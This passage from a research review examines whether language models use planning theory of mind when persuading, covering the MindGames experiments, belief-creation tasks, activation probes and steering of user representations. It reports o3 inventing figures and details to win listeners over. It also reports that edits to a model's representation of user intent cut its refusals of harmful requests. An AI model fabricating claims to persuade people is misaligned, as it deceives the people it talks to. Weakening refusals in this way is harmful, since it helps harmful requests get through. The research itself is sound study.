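In the experiments so far, persuaders rarely had to work out what listeners thought, because listeners usually stated their reasons in a survey, a post or the chat itself. When listeners don't state their reasons, the persuader has to find them out before it can tailor its arguments to them. This requires theory of mind, the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they believe and want.

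### Predicting a character and changing a listener

Psychologists often test theory of mind with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The child being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child apparently has to separate what Sally believes from what is true.

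In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests without being trained for them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how others soon contested the claim. Small changes to the test stories sharply reduced the models' accuracy. For example, if the cupboards in a story have transparent doors, the character can see where the object is and no longer has a false belief. GPT-4o later scored little better than chance on difficult stories generated by a program called ExploreToM.

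Newer models do better on such stories. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether having information about an object's location affects a model's estimate of where a character thinks it is. GPT-5 was almost perfect. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12% to 35% and seemed to be estimating where the object might be rather than where the character believed it was.

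Moore and colleagues argue that even a perfect score on the Sally-Anne false-belief test would reveal little about persuasion. A model can predict where Sally will look by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her. The test also never requires the model to ask Sally anything or change what she does.

Planning theory of mind requires both, along with a causal understanding of the other person's beliefs and desires. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman. A spectator might predict that the woman whose mother works nights will oppose the driving charge. A planner would ask why she opposes it, learn about her mother's shifts, and then tell her that driving is free at night, because that should change her mind.

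### A game in which the persuader has to ask

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals on a subject such as school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect three attributes, which makes nine facts. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and chooses the proposal with the highest total score on these preferences. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the listener starts out knowing only five. The persuader has eight messages to win the listener over to one particular proposal.

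In this invented game, the listener likes all three attributes and the persuader wants her to choose proposal A.

| Proposal | Animal welfare | Student choice | School budget | Total she can see | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (hidden: disclose) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +1 (hidden: keep back) | 0 | +1 (hidden: keep back) | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (hidden: disclose) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

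The listener starts out preferring C. If the persuader tells her that A increases student choice, A only ties with C. If it also tells her that C harms animal welfare, C falls to 0 and she switches to A. But if she learns all four hidden facts, she chooses B. The persuader therefore has to disclose these two facts and withhold the other two.

Another listener might dislike student choice, and then the fact that helped A would hurt A instead. Likes and dislikes vary from game to game, so no fixed set of facts works on everyone. The persuader can see what the listener likes and already knows in the *revealed* condition, but has to ask or infer it in the *hidden* condition.

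The listener in the original version is a programmed bot. It answers questions truthfully, accepts every claim about the proposals as true, and gives no information unless asked. Flattery, stories and moral appeals have no effect on it, and when proposals tie, it keeps the one it preferred first. GPT-4o detects the facts and questions in each message, and the bot replies from a script.

### What a random persuader would achieve

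For comparison, Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by disclosing *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some. Of the nine facts, the persuader must disclose two to win, loses if it discloses either of two others, and is unaffected by the remaining five. The one-in-three chance of guessing the right proposal would be the wrong comparison, because the bot rejects A both at the start and when it knows everything.

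- Each disclosure avoids the fatal facts with probability 7/9, so all *n* of them do with probability (7/9)ⁿ.
- In that case, every disclosure is one of the other seven facts. The chance that a particular necessary fact never comes up is (6/7)ⁿ.
- Doubling this covers both necessary facts, but it counts the cases where neither comes up twice. These have probability (5/7)ⁿ, so the formula adds that back once.

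The chance of winning is therefore:

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

With six disclosures, the chance is 0.221 × (1 − 0.793 + 0.133) = 0.221 × 0.340, or 7.5%. Six is the best number for a random persuader. With two disclosures the chance is only 2.5%, because both have to be the necessary facts, and with twelve it is 3.4%, because the persuader has usually disclosed a fatal fact by then.

In the game in the table, a random persuader might win somewhat more often than the formula's 7.5%. If the bot has already switched to A and then learns one fatal fact, A and B tie and the bot stays with A. Moore and colleagues used a higher threshold of 10% for the games against the bot.

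A persuader can also beat this baseline without much theory of mind, as the researchers acknowledge. In the game above, it could ask only which proposal the bot prefers, hear "C", and then disclose everything about A and C but nothing about B. It would win without learning what the bot likes about any proposal. This strategy fails in games where disclosing one of the facts about A would lose the game, but because it works in others, beating chance does not prove that a person or model has planning theory of mind.

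### Three kinds of listener

For the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues had o3 play about 200 games against the bot in each condition. They compared it with 124 people who, for the earlier paper, had together played 202 games in the hidden condition and 199 in the revealed condition.

The researchers then replaced the bot with human listeners. In a role-play experiment with 152 participants, listeners were assigned likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In another experiment, with 79 participants, listeners used their own values, which the researchers inferred from a survey. Listeners did not know whether o3 or a person was trying to persuade them.

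Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in each experiment. Of 413 role-play games, they excluded 47 that ended early and another 182 in which the listener's choice before the conversation didn't match the one her assigned values implied, leaving 184. Of 422 games in the experiment with people's own values, they excluded 52 unfinished games and 224 mismatches, leaving 146.

| Listener and condition | Games kept (human / o3) | Won by humans | Won by o3 | Questions per game (human / o3) | Facts disclosed per game (human / o3) |
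|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, hidden | 202 / about 200 | 29% | 6% | 6.1 / 4.7 | 2.5 / 5.3 |
| Bot, revealed | 199 / about 200 | 22% | 65% | 3.4 / 3.3 | 2.4 / 4.0 |
| Role-play, hidden | 44 / 43 | 34% | 51% | 1.6 / 0.4 | 1.9 / 4.4 |
| Role-play, revealed | 62 / 35 | 35% | 66% | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 3.7 |
| Own values, hidden | 57 / 23 | 37% | 43% | 1.3 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 5.1 |
| Own values, revealed | 48 / 18 | 54% | 94% | 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.8 / 4.9 |

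When the listener was a bot, humans did better than o3 if the listener's mental states were hidden, but o3 did much better than humans if they were revealed. With human listeners, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when the mental states were revealed.

The last row rests on 17 wins in 18 games. The exclusions in that experiment also removed more than 70% of o3's completed games, compared with about half of the human persuaders'. Listeners made their initial choice before receiving any message, so o3 can't have caused the mismatches, but the remaining games may have involved an unusual group of people. When Moore and colleagues put the mismatched games back in, o3 still beat humans when states were revealed, and it also beat them when states were hidden. However, o3's results no longer differed significantly between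 the two conditions, so it is unclear how much seeing the survey answers helped it.

The human results against the bot are also less impressive than they look. Some participants won every game and others won none, so 29% doesn't describe a typical player. Seeing what the bot liked and knew didn't help participants either, which is odd if their difficulty was finding this out. A persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble just reading and understanding the instructions.

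### Eliciting a mental state and computing with one

Moore and colleagues point out that when what the listener knows and wants is hidden, a persuader has to *elicit* it and then *compute* which disclosures will change her choice. In the revealed condition, the persuader only has to compute. o3 won about three times as often as humans in that condition, so its failure in the hidden condition probably lay mostly in eliciting.

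Yet o3 did ask questions, only 1.4 fewer per game than humans. In one published game about AI policy, it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It made the same case twice more before asking, in its fourth message, whether the bot valued those things. The bot replied that it disliked both. In its next message, o3 argued that faster progress would be good anyway. By its last message, o3 had learned that the bot disliked all three attributes, and it calculated a score for each proposal that put A ahead. To get this result, it invented a much larger effect on safety than on the other attributes, and the bot ignored the calculation.

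o3's calculations in that game were competent, apart from the invented numbers, but it described A's effects before finding out whether the bot would like them, and it couldn't take back what it had disclosed. In the 2025 paper, Moore and colleagues found a similar difference between humans and o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, while humans disclosed about 0.5 and asked more questions. Humans won no games after one message, 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight, which suggests they gained nothing useful from the bot's replies.

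In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview revealed so much that it could no longer win. So most of its failures must have had another cause, such as never disclosing the right pair of facts.

A persuader that asks questions to learn about the listener should ask more when it lacks the answers than when it already has them. Against the bot, humans asked 2.7 more questions with hidden states than with revealed ones, while o3 asked only 1.4 more. In the role-play experiment, o3 did the opposite of what we would expect, asking 2.2 questions when the listener's values were already in its prompt and 0.4 when they weren't. Many of o3's questions may have followed a common pattern in persuasive writing, such as asking whether a benefit matters to the listener before praising it.

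### Could o1-preview have done it if prompted?

The 2025 paper includes four variations of the hidden game that help to locate the failure. Each model played only 20 games of each.

A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not improve the results, but a transcript of a successful game did. With that transcript in the prompt, o1-preview won 60% of the time, compared with about 20% in the standard version. It won 80% when it had to choose its moves from an explicit list, which included asking what the listener likes and knows. This is about the same as the 78% it won when the listener's mental states were revealed to it.

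Apparently, o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but it usually didn't do so on its own. Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as essential to theory of mind, because it implies having a model of the other agent. But o1-preview could lack the habit of asking rather than the ability, and developers can change a model's habits through post-training or a better prompt. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the explicit list of questions, and models without extended reasoning did not improve at all, so the result doesn't extend to language models in general.

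In the fourth variation, the persuader was a scientist who wanted an automated screening system to approve an experiment with rare metals, so there was supposedly no mind to understand. The instructions also avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Moore and colleagues report that o1-preview did no better with these changes. Its difficulty may therefore be with gathering information before acting, whatever the information is about. This fits one of the alternative explanations they raise in the 2026 paper, that o3 is weak at planning over several steps. Hidden states add such steps, so comparing the two conditions can't separate poor planning from poor theory of mind.

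### An unhelpful bot and an imperfect classifier

One of the two further explanations that Moore and colleagues raise for the 6% is that o3 may have failed to ask because it expected the listener to cooperate. In nearly all the conversation that language models learn from, people volunteer relevant information and give some sign of what they want. The bot was unusually unhelpful by comparison. This explains the behaviour well, but it gives little reason to credit o3 with planning theory of mind, because the human players faced the same bot and asked more questions when they needed to.

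The other explanation is that GPT-4o misread some messages. In a check of 74 messages, it agreed with a human rater 89% of the time on whether a message disclosed a fact and 95% of the time on whether it asked about the listener. All of its errors on disclosures were omissions, and it missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. If the bot missed each of the two necessary facts at that rate, it would register both in only 58% of the games where a persuader disclosed them. Adjusting for this would raise o3's 6% to about 10%, still close to chance. Since the bot repeats each fact it registers, a persuader could notice an omission and state the fact again.

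o3's success with revealed states makes classifier error less likely still. The same classifier read those messages, and the bot evidently understood enough of them for o3 to win 65% of the time. Errors in detecting questions could matter more in the hidden condition, where the persuader depends on the answers, but GPT-4o missed only 3 of 17.

### Why people were easier to persuade

When o3 wasn't told what the listener knew and wanted, replacing the bot with role-playing humans raised its success rate from 6% to 51%, although o3 asked fewer questions. This is partly because people volunteer information. For example, a listener who asks which option is best for animals reveals what she values. If listeners do this enough, the hidden condition becomes more like the revealed one, where o3 does well.

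To test whether this was the whole explanation, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen given the same facts as each human listener. If o3 had used what people volunteered to choose the right facts, those facts should have convinced the bot too. But the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of the role-play games with hidden states. In the games with people's own values, o3 won 66% of games with human listeners and would have won 12% with the bot, combining both conditions.

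These simulated figures are probably too low, because the human listeners could read facts that the GPT-4o classifier missed. The same rough adjustment as before raises 2% to about 3.5%, still far below 51%, so o3 must have succeeded largely in ways that would not have worked on the bot.

Some of those means were innocent. In 20% of the role-play games, the listener and the simulated bot made different choices that were equally good for the listener, given the information disclosed. The bot never gives way in a tie, but a person may well go along with a partner who clearly wants one option, since she loses nothing by it. In another 19%, the person's choice was better for her, judged on all the facts, than the bot's would have been. The person's choice was never worse than the bot's, so o3 did not win these games by tricking people into making choices that were bad by their assigned values.

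o3 also used arguments that had no place in the bot's arithmetic. In one role-play game it told a listener that a larger menu would lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their food, which would cancel the savings. In a game about ocean energy, it described turbines that would raise local biodiversity by 20% and a 2% royalty for coastal towns. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect an attribute, so o3 had invented these details. When one listener said that the health of the oceans mattered most to her, o3 answered with reefs, kelp and less acidic water. This was tailored to what she had said, but it was tailoring of the kind that fluent response also predicts.

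Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have won by flooding people with information. Political experiments have linked the number of claims to persuasion, but the evidence for such a link in Moore and colleagues' study is weak. In the analysis that controlled for the volume of information, the number of different facts disclosed was not significantly related to success with human listeners, but this count includes only the nine official facts and leaves out everything o3 made up. In the role-play games, longer messages were associated with less success.

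### Whether o3 persuades without planning theory of mind

The title of the 2026 paper states that large language models persuade without planning theory of mind. The argument is that o3 persuaded people despite showing no sign of this ability against the bot, where success requires it. The results support the claim that persuading people doesn't *require* the ability. In the role-play games with hidden states, o3 asked a question in fewer than half the games on average but still won about half of them.

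The human persuaders had won 29% of hidden games against the bot, but in the role-play games their disclosures would have persuaded it only 2% of the time, the same rate as o3's. Moore and colleagues infer that people can plan around what a listener knows and wants, but don't when a cooperative listener makes it unnecessary. This is plausible, but the evidence that people have this ability comes from the bot experiment. In the conversations with real listeners, o3 and humans showed about equally little sign of it.

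It is harder to conclude that o3 lacks the ability. Moore and colleagues usually write only that o3 shows "no evidence" of it, and they accept that its behaviour could have several causes. They also propose that o3 understands minds associatively, whereas humans understand them causally. The hidden games give this some support, since a persuader with a causal model of the bot should notice that it doesn't know the bot's values. The revealed games fit the proposal less well, because winning them usually means predicting that one new fact will change the bot's choice and that another will change it too far. A causal model of the bot is meant for roughly this kind of prediction, and o3 managed it with payoffs that varied from game to game.

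But o3 might have used a simpler method, mentioning good points about its own proposal and bad points about the listener's favourite, and saying nothing about the third proposal. The published results don't show how often this rule would have won. A useful comparison would use games where the rule picks the wrong facts and correct prediction picks the right ones. The model's internal processing during play is a separate question, because a system could represent a belief and still not act on it.

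Moore and colleagues predict that humans will be better than o3 at persuading listeners who think hard, because an argument tailored to a listener's own reasons should matter more to someone who examines it. They have not tested this. Role-playing listeners had a financial reason to examine the proposals carefully, and o3 still persuaded them at least as often as people did, which counts somewhat against the prediction.

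### Rival tasks and newer models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of MindGames with a 2026 model. The 6% figure could be out of date, since o3's main weakness was failing to ask in time. Newer studies have tested parts of the ability in other ways.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create beliefs by acting instead of talking. For example, a model could make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room by bringing both of them there, sending Liam out and then moving Ava. Goals could combine up to three such beliefs, including beliefs about what someone else believes. Each goal also had a version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story.

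This allows a direct test of the objection to spectator tasks. The percentages below come from the published counts for the 440 goals that included a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created every required belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

For three of these models, a good score as a spectator was weak evidence of the ability to create beliefs, as the objection predicts. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it outperformed the 40 human participants at creating beliefs. In 74 cases it succeeded although it had wrongly answered a question about the same situation. But its results varied more than the human participants' did when the same goals were placed in a different setting, such as a hospital instead of a hotel. Slater and colleagues suggest that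 models may rely more on associations between words than people do.

Success in this task is consistent with o3's failure against the bot. The characters went wherever the model sent them, believed what they saw, and had no desires for it to discover. The model had to work out what they would believe but didn't have to elicit any information from them, so GPT-5's 80% is best compared with o3's 65% in the revealed condition.

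*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can persuade a listener whose psychological profile is hidden from them. A language model plays the listener, who may be firmly convinced, feel that the proposal threatens her identity, resent pressure or be torn between two wishes. Each kind of resistance calls for a different approach, but the persuader sees only the conversation. The best of five models not trained for this task, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, won full agreement in 25.8% of 120 scenarios. A small model trained against this kind of listener reached 52.5%. Outright rejections were rare (4% to 11% for every system), and the systems differed mainly in how often the conversation ended without a decision.

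The low score for untrained models is consistent with them being poor at finding out why someone resists. But the study never gave the persuader the listener's profile, so the models could equally have failed at working out what to say. The simulated listener is also a model following written rules, and it may respond well to an approach that wouldn't persuade a person. MindGames separates failures to learn about the listener from failures to work out what to say by running the same game with and without giving the persuader the information it needs.

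Simulated listeners can respond to persuasion differently from people, as Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had GPT-5 try to persuade human participants, who rated their belief again after each of its messages. Of 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 shifted substantially at first and then partly drifted back. An ordinary language model playing the listener did not reproduce this well. Another model rated the simulated listener's conversations and belief changes at 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people. A simulated listener that kept explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs, and updated them after each message, scored 81.3.

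Ratings after every message could also show researchers which arguments failed and help them test whether a persuader learns from the failure. In this experiment, GPT-5 would have had to infer from the listener's replies that an argument had failed. The published analysis relates GPT-5's rhetoric to how much people's views changed, not to what GPT-5 had learned from the listeners.

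## What a model represents internally about its listener

In MindGames, o3's behaviour showed no sign of planning around hidden beliefs, but a model can hold information about a listener without acting on it. Researchers can look for that information directly in open models, which anyone can download, by examining their activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every piece of text in a conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

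### Reading a trait from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To build one for education, researchers collect conversations with users who do and don't have a degree, record the model's activations at the end of each, and fit one weight for each number. The probe multiplies the activations by their weights, adds the results to a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

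P(degree) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. For example, with just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

A probe that accurately predicts a user's education from a model's activations shows that the activations contain information about education, but not that the model uses this information to write a reply. The activations reflect the user's vocabulary, spelling and topic, and a probe can learn to infer education from these even if the model never does.

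The probe may also be reacting to words instead of the person. In a talk called *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether a chatbot has "a world model or a word model". They had trained a probe on conversations in which GPT-4 played the users, and it distinguished upper from lower socioeconomic status with 97% accuracy. It classed someone who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it might have been reacting only to the name of the car. To test this, they compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and did the same for cheaper brands. A probe that reacted only to the brand would give the same estimate for both sentences. They took the results as evidence that the probe captured something about the user.

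Other probes seem more dependent on vocabulary. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an age probe that classed "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" as a child's words, and found that age-related nouns were responsible. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used conversations in which users stated one age but talked like a stereotype of another. When self-described adults talked like children, the probe's score for "child" was 20.8, while directly asking the model gave a score of 0.0. Across ten pairings of stated and stereotypical age, the probe's score ranged from 0 to 20.8, and the direct question never scored above 1.2. A probe can therefore disagree with the model's own answer about the user, and neither result shows what shapes the model's other replies.

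### Changing the representation

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Researchers usually average the activations for each of two groups of users, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. The conversation stays the same, so any change in the reply must come from the edit. Researchers also compare the result with that of a random edit of the same size, because any disturbance can alter what a model writes.

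In 2024, Viégas, Wattenberg and their colleagues built a dashboard for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. It showed users the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change those estimates. In one example, a user asked how to travel from Boston to Hawaii. The chatbot offered direct or connecting flights when socioeconomic status was set to middle, but claimed there were no direct flights when it was set to low. These answers contradict each other, so the edit changed the facts the user received as well as the tone.

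In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used probes to measure how a user's attributes affect the model's representation, then edited the representation to measure its effect on the reply. Both steps need to succeed, because a model might represent a trait it never uses, and an edit might change replies even if it is unrelated to how the model normally represents users.

Results from artificial users may not carry over to real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short messages that stated or hinted at a trait, and tested them on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On similar messages, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On natural conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations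 scored 0.70 to 0.72. But the real users' traits were unknown, so the scores on natural conversations measure agreement with the model's own multiple-choice answers about those users. The low scores therefore show that the probes and the model's answers disagree, but not which is closer to what the model uses.

In their own method, Holmov and colleagues use two copies of the same model. The first copy processes a conversation, and a trained "read" map compresses its activations into 128 numbers. The second copy receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, and a trained "write" map adds the 128 numbers to its activations. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy gives the answers the model would give with the conversation in its input. They did this for 13 attributes, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts.

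They could then edit the 128 numbers, for example to change the model's representation of the user from male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for edits to the ordinary activations and 13% for random ones. But 37% of answers about other attributes changed too, so the edits did not change only one belief. The results were less clear in Qwen3-8B, where even random edits changed 27% of answers.

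These figures come from the kind of question the maps were trained on, so refusals are a better test of whether the representation affects other behaviour. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign, Llama-3.1-8B refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%. Editing the user's apparent gender changed refusals about as little as a random edit did. They concluded that the model's representation of the user's intent is part of its safety behaviour.

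The edit may instead have made the model represent the request itself as less harmful, even though its wording stayed the same. Most of the examples of bad intent probably came from the adversarial prompts, so the direction for intent could represent harmful text as easily as a harmful person. It also nearly coincided with the directions for a hostile style, distrust of AI and low tolerance for error, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction).

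### A user's identity or a continuing topic

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on conversations that never state who the user is. For each of nine demographic groups, GPT-4o wrote 50 pairs of dialogues on the same topics. One dialogue in each pair contained hints such as foods, hobbies or cultural references, and both ended by asking for five films.

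The more the hints changed the activations, the more they tended to change the recommendations. The highest correlation was 0.87, in Llama-3-8B, for hints that the user was Asian. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was white changed none. The correlations were also much weaker for white users, which is partly inevitable when the recommendations don't change.

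Yan and colleagues then subtracted the direction associated with each kind of hint. In Qwen3-8B, when a conversation contained hints of both race and age, this lowered the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of a film in a list of five. A random edit had almost no effect. However, the edit subtracted five times the amount needed to remove the signal, which reversed the signal and made it four times as large (*s* − 5*s* = −4*s*). The result is good evidence that the direction can influence recommendations, but it doesn't show how much the original signal contributed.

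Removing one trait's influence without affecting another was harder. In 18 tests on two-trait conversations, the targeted trait's content fell significantly in seven, and the other trait's content stayed the same in only three of those seven.

Yan and colleagues avoid claiming that the models first infer a demographic identity and then choose films to suit it. A mention of Kwanzaa makes related films more likely because they continue the topic, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of representing the user as Black. Even when editing a model's internal state changes its reply, the model may only be producing a fluent response to the topic, because a fluent response also has internal causes that an edit can change.

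The most capable systems are harder to examine because outside researchers can't usually access their activations. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead, and found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular, recognised AI researcher. This shows that who the user seems to be can affect how newer models behave, but not how those models represent the user internally.

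### Tracking what someone believes

To persuade the woman whose mother works nights, a model would need to represent that she thinks her mother will have to pay, even though driving is free at night. Knowing that the woman is middle-aged or has a degree would be of limited use. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model keeps such a belief separate from the facts. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and traced how parts of the model's activations affected its answers.

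Suppose the model reads a story in which Ann fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a cup with tea. The model gives each character, object and state an internal tag for its order in the story. When someone asks what Ann believes is in the jug, the model uses the tags for Ann and the jug to find the tag of the matching state, which it then uses to retrieve the word "milk". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. If the story mentions that Ann can see Ben, another lookback retrieves what Ben did and adds it to the information about Ann's beliefs.

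The same words can lead to different answers depending on who saw what, so this is more than a link between a topic and a likely answer. It also suggests that a model needn't maintain a full picture of someone's mind, since it can assemble the relevant belief when a question requires it. But the questions about these stories name the character and the object, while a persuader has to recognise without that cue that a belief matters, and its listener may never have stated it.

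Linear probes are poorly suited to finding such beliefs in conversation, because researchers must choose the categories in advance. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Such an assistant might answer open questions, such as why the model thinks the woman opposes the charge. But it could also infer an answer from traces of her messages in the activations, even if the persuading model had not inferred one itself.

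### Probes of persuasion dialogues

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to identify whether the listener was persuaded, the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy. The training data consisted of about 100 dialogues per category, written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on another set of synthetic dialogues and on conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity.

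AUROC measures how well the probe detected success. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the synthetic dialogues, the probe reached 1 on the second-to-last turn but performed poorly for most of the conversation. In the charity conversations, it did best on the listener's turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically announced whether they would donate.

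So the probe mostly recognised a decision once the listener had expressed it. That is useful for finding where persuasion happened in a large set of transcripts, but a persuader choosing its next argument needs to predict the listener's response. The probe could also mistake politeness for persuasion. In one conversation, its estimate fell when the listener refused to donate and rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day.

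One possible early signal came from the personality probes, whose readings of low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified many unpersuaded listeners by turns 3 to 5. But Jaipersaud and colleagues had added unsuccessful conversations generated by GPT-4.1 to balance the data, so the probes may have been partly distinguishing GPT-4.1's writing from people's. The probes were also no more accurate overall than asking a model.

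The strategy probe sorted the persuader's appeals into logic, emotion and credibility. Its results were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than those from prompting Llama-3.2-3B directly were. The accuracy of both methods is hard to judge, because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly on which strategy a message used (Cohen's κ = 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete).

Llama-3.2-3B only read these dialogues, and Jaipersaud and colleagues didn't edit its activations. The probes therefore show what a model's activations contain when it reads a dialogue, but not how a model that is persuading someone uses such information to choose its words.

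### Forecasting what will move a listener

A system that steers a particular listener needs some estimate of which argument will move her most. Forecasts of attitude change can look accurate without containing that information. We can divide the change that argument *a* produces in person *i* into four parts:

change = μ + pᵢ + qₐ + mᵢₐ

In this model, μ is the average change, pᵢ is how easy person i is to move, qₐ is how well argument a works on everyone, and mᵢₐ is how well argument a suits person i. When the persuader chooses an argument for one listener, μ and pᵢ are the same for every option. qₐ differs between arguments but is the same for every listener, so only mᵢₐ gives the persuader a reason to choose different arguments for different people.

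In the earlier example, the argument about clean air moved parents by 8 points and others by 6, while night buses moved parents by 6 and others by 7. The average is 6.75. Parents move 0.25 points more than average, clean air works 0.25 points better than average, and matching the argument to the group adds another 0.75. A forecast that left out this last part would still correctly predict that parents move more and that clean air works better on average, but it would favor clean air for everyone, even though night buses work better on people who aren't parents.

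One way to forecast how a listener will respond is to have a language model play the listener. In their study of turn-by-turn persuasion, Moore and colleagues tested such simulated listeners with a deliberately bad persuader, which only repeated that the proposition was true or false. An ordinary simulated listener moved 7.6 points further for this persuader than for GPT-5. In one case, both persuaders opposed the proposition that governments should have the right to censor the internet. From the same starting belief, GPT-5 moved the simulated listener by less than 1 point, and the bad persuader moved it by 89 points.

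A persuader that relied on this forecast might repeat itself rather than give reasons. The listeners were simulated without extended reasoning, though, so a model that used it might do better. Playing a listener may also require different abilities from predicting a listener's response.

Moore and colleagues also simulated a listener that updates explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs. Its beliefs moved 6.9 points less in response to the bad persuader than to GPT-5. Using data from 76 participants, the researchers compared its beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar ones. Its average error was 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for each of the two ordinary language-model listeners and 15.1 when another real person served as the forecast. Moore and colleagues consider these differences too small to settle which simulator is better. The errors also combine all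 four parts of the change, so they don't show whether any simulator could choose the best argument for a given person.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes a simpler way to test whether a model encodes what may follow its reply. The model is given a user's question and an assistant's answer, then writes the user's next message. Researchers could adapt this test by giving the model two arguments and checking whether it predicts the different responses a particular listener actually gives to them. Success would show that the model can predict the listener's reactions, but not that it uses those predictions to choose between the arguments.

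### From a representation to the choice of an argument

The experiments on activations show that models can encode traits of a user, and that editing related directions can change a model's answers about flights and films, and whether it refuses requests. The work on simulated listeners is about forecasts. None of these experiments shows a persuading model using a representation of its listener to predict the effects of possible arguments and choose between them accordingly. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did choose replies by their predicted effect, but it was a separate model, so its choices don't show that the persuader itself made such predictions.

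One of the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied is the kind of evidence a user prefers, such as personal stories or data. As a first step, researchers could edit a model's representation of this attribute while it argues for the driving charge. If the model switched from traffic statistics to a story about a nurse, its representation of the listener would evidently affect its choice of argument. But the link could still be associative, since writing about people who like stories tends to contain stories.

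To test whether the model chooses arguments by their expected effect, researchers would need to find where it represents how much each argument is likely to raise the woman's support. They could increase this estimate for the argument about free night hours and see whether the model becomes more likely to use it. They could then make the same edit after instructing the model to *lower* her support. If the edit only makes the topic of night hours more prominent, the model should mention it more often under both instructions. If the model uses the estimate to choose what to say, it should avoid the argument when told to lower her support.

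## Training that selects replies by their effect on people

Engineers can build a system that chooses arguments by their expected effect on listeners, whether or not language models do this unaided. Effects on listeners then certainly help determine what the system writes, but it is an open question how much information about each listener the system needs.

### Three replies and two listeners

Let *h* be the history, meaning everything the system has been given about the listener and the conversation, and let *r* be a possible reply. A system that selects by effect follows this rule:

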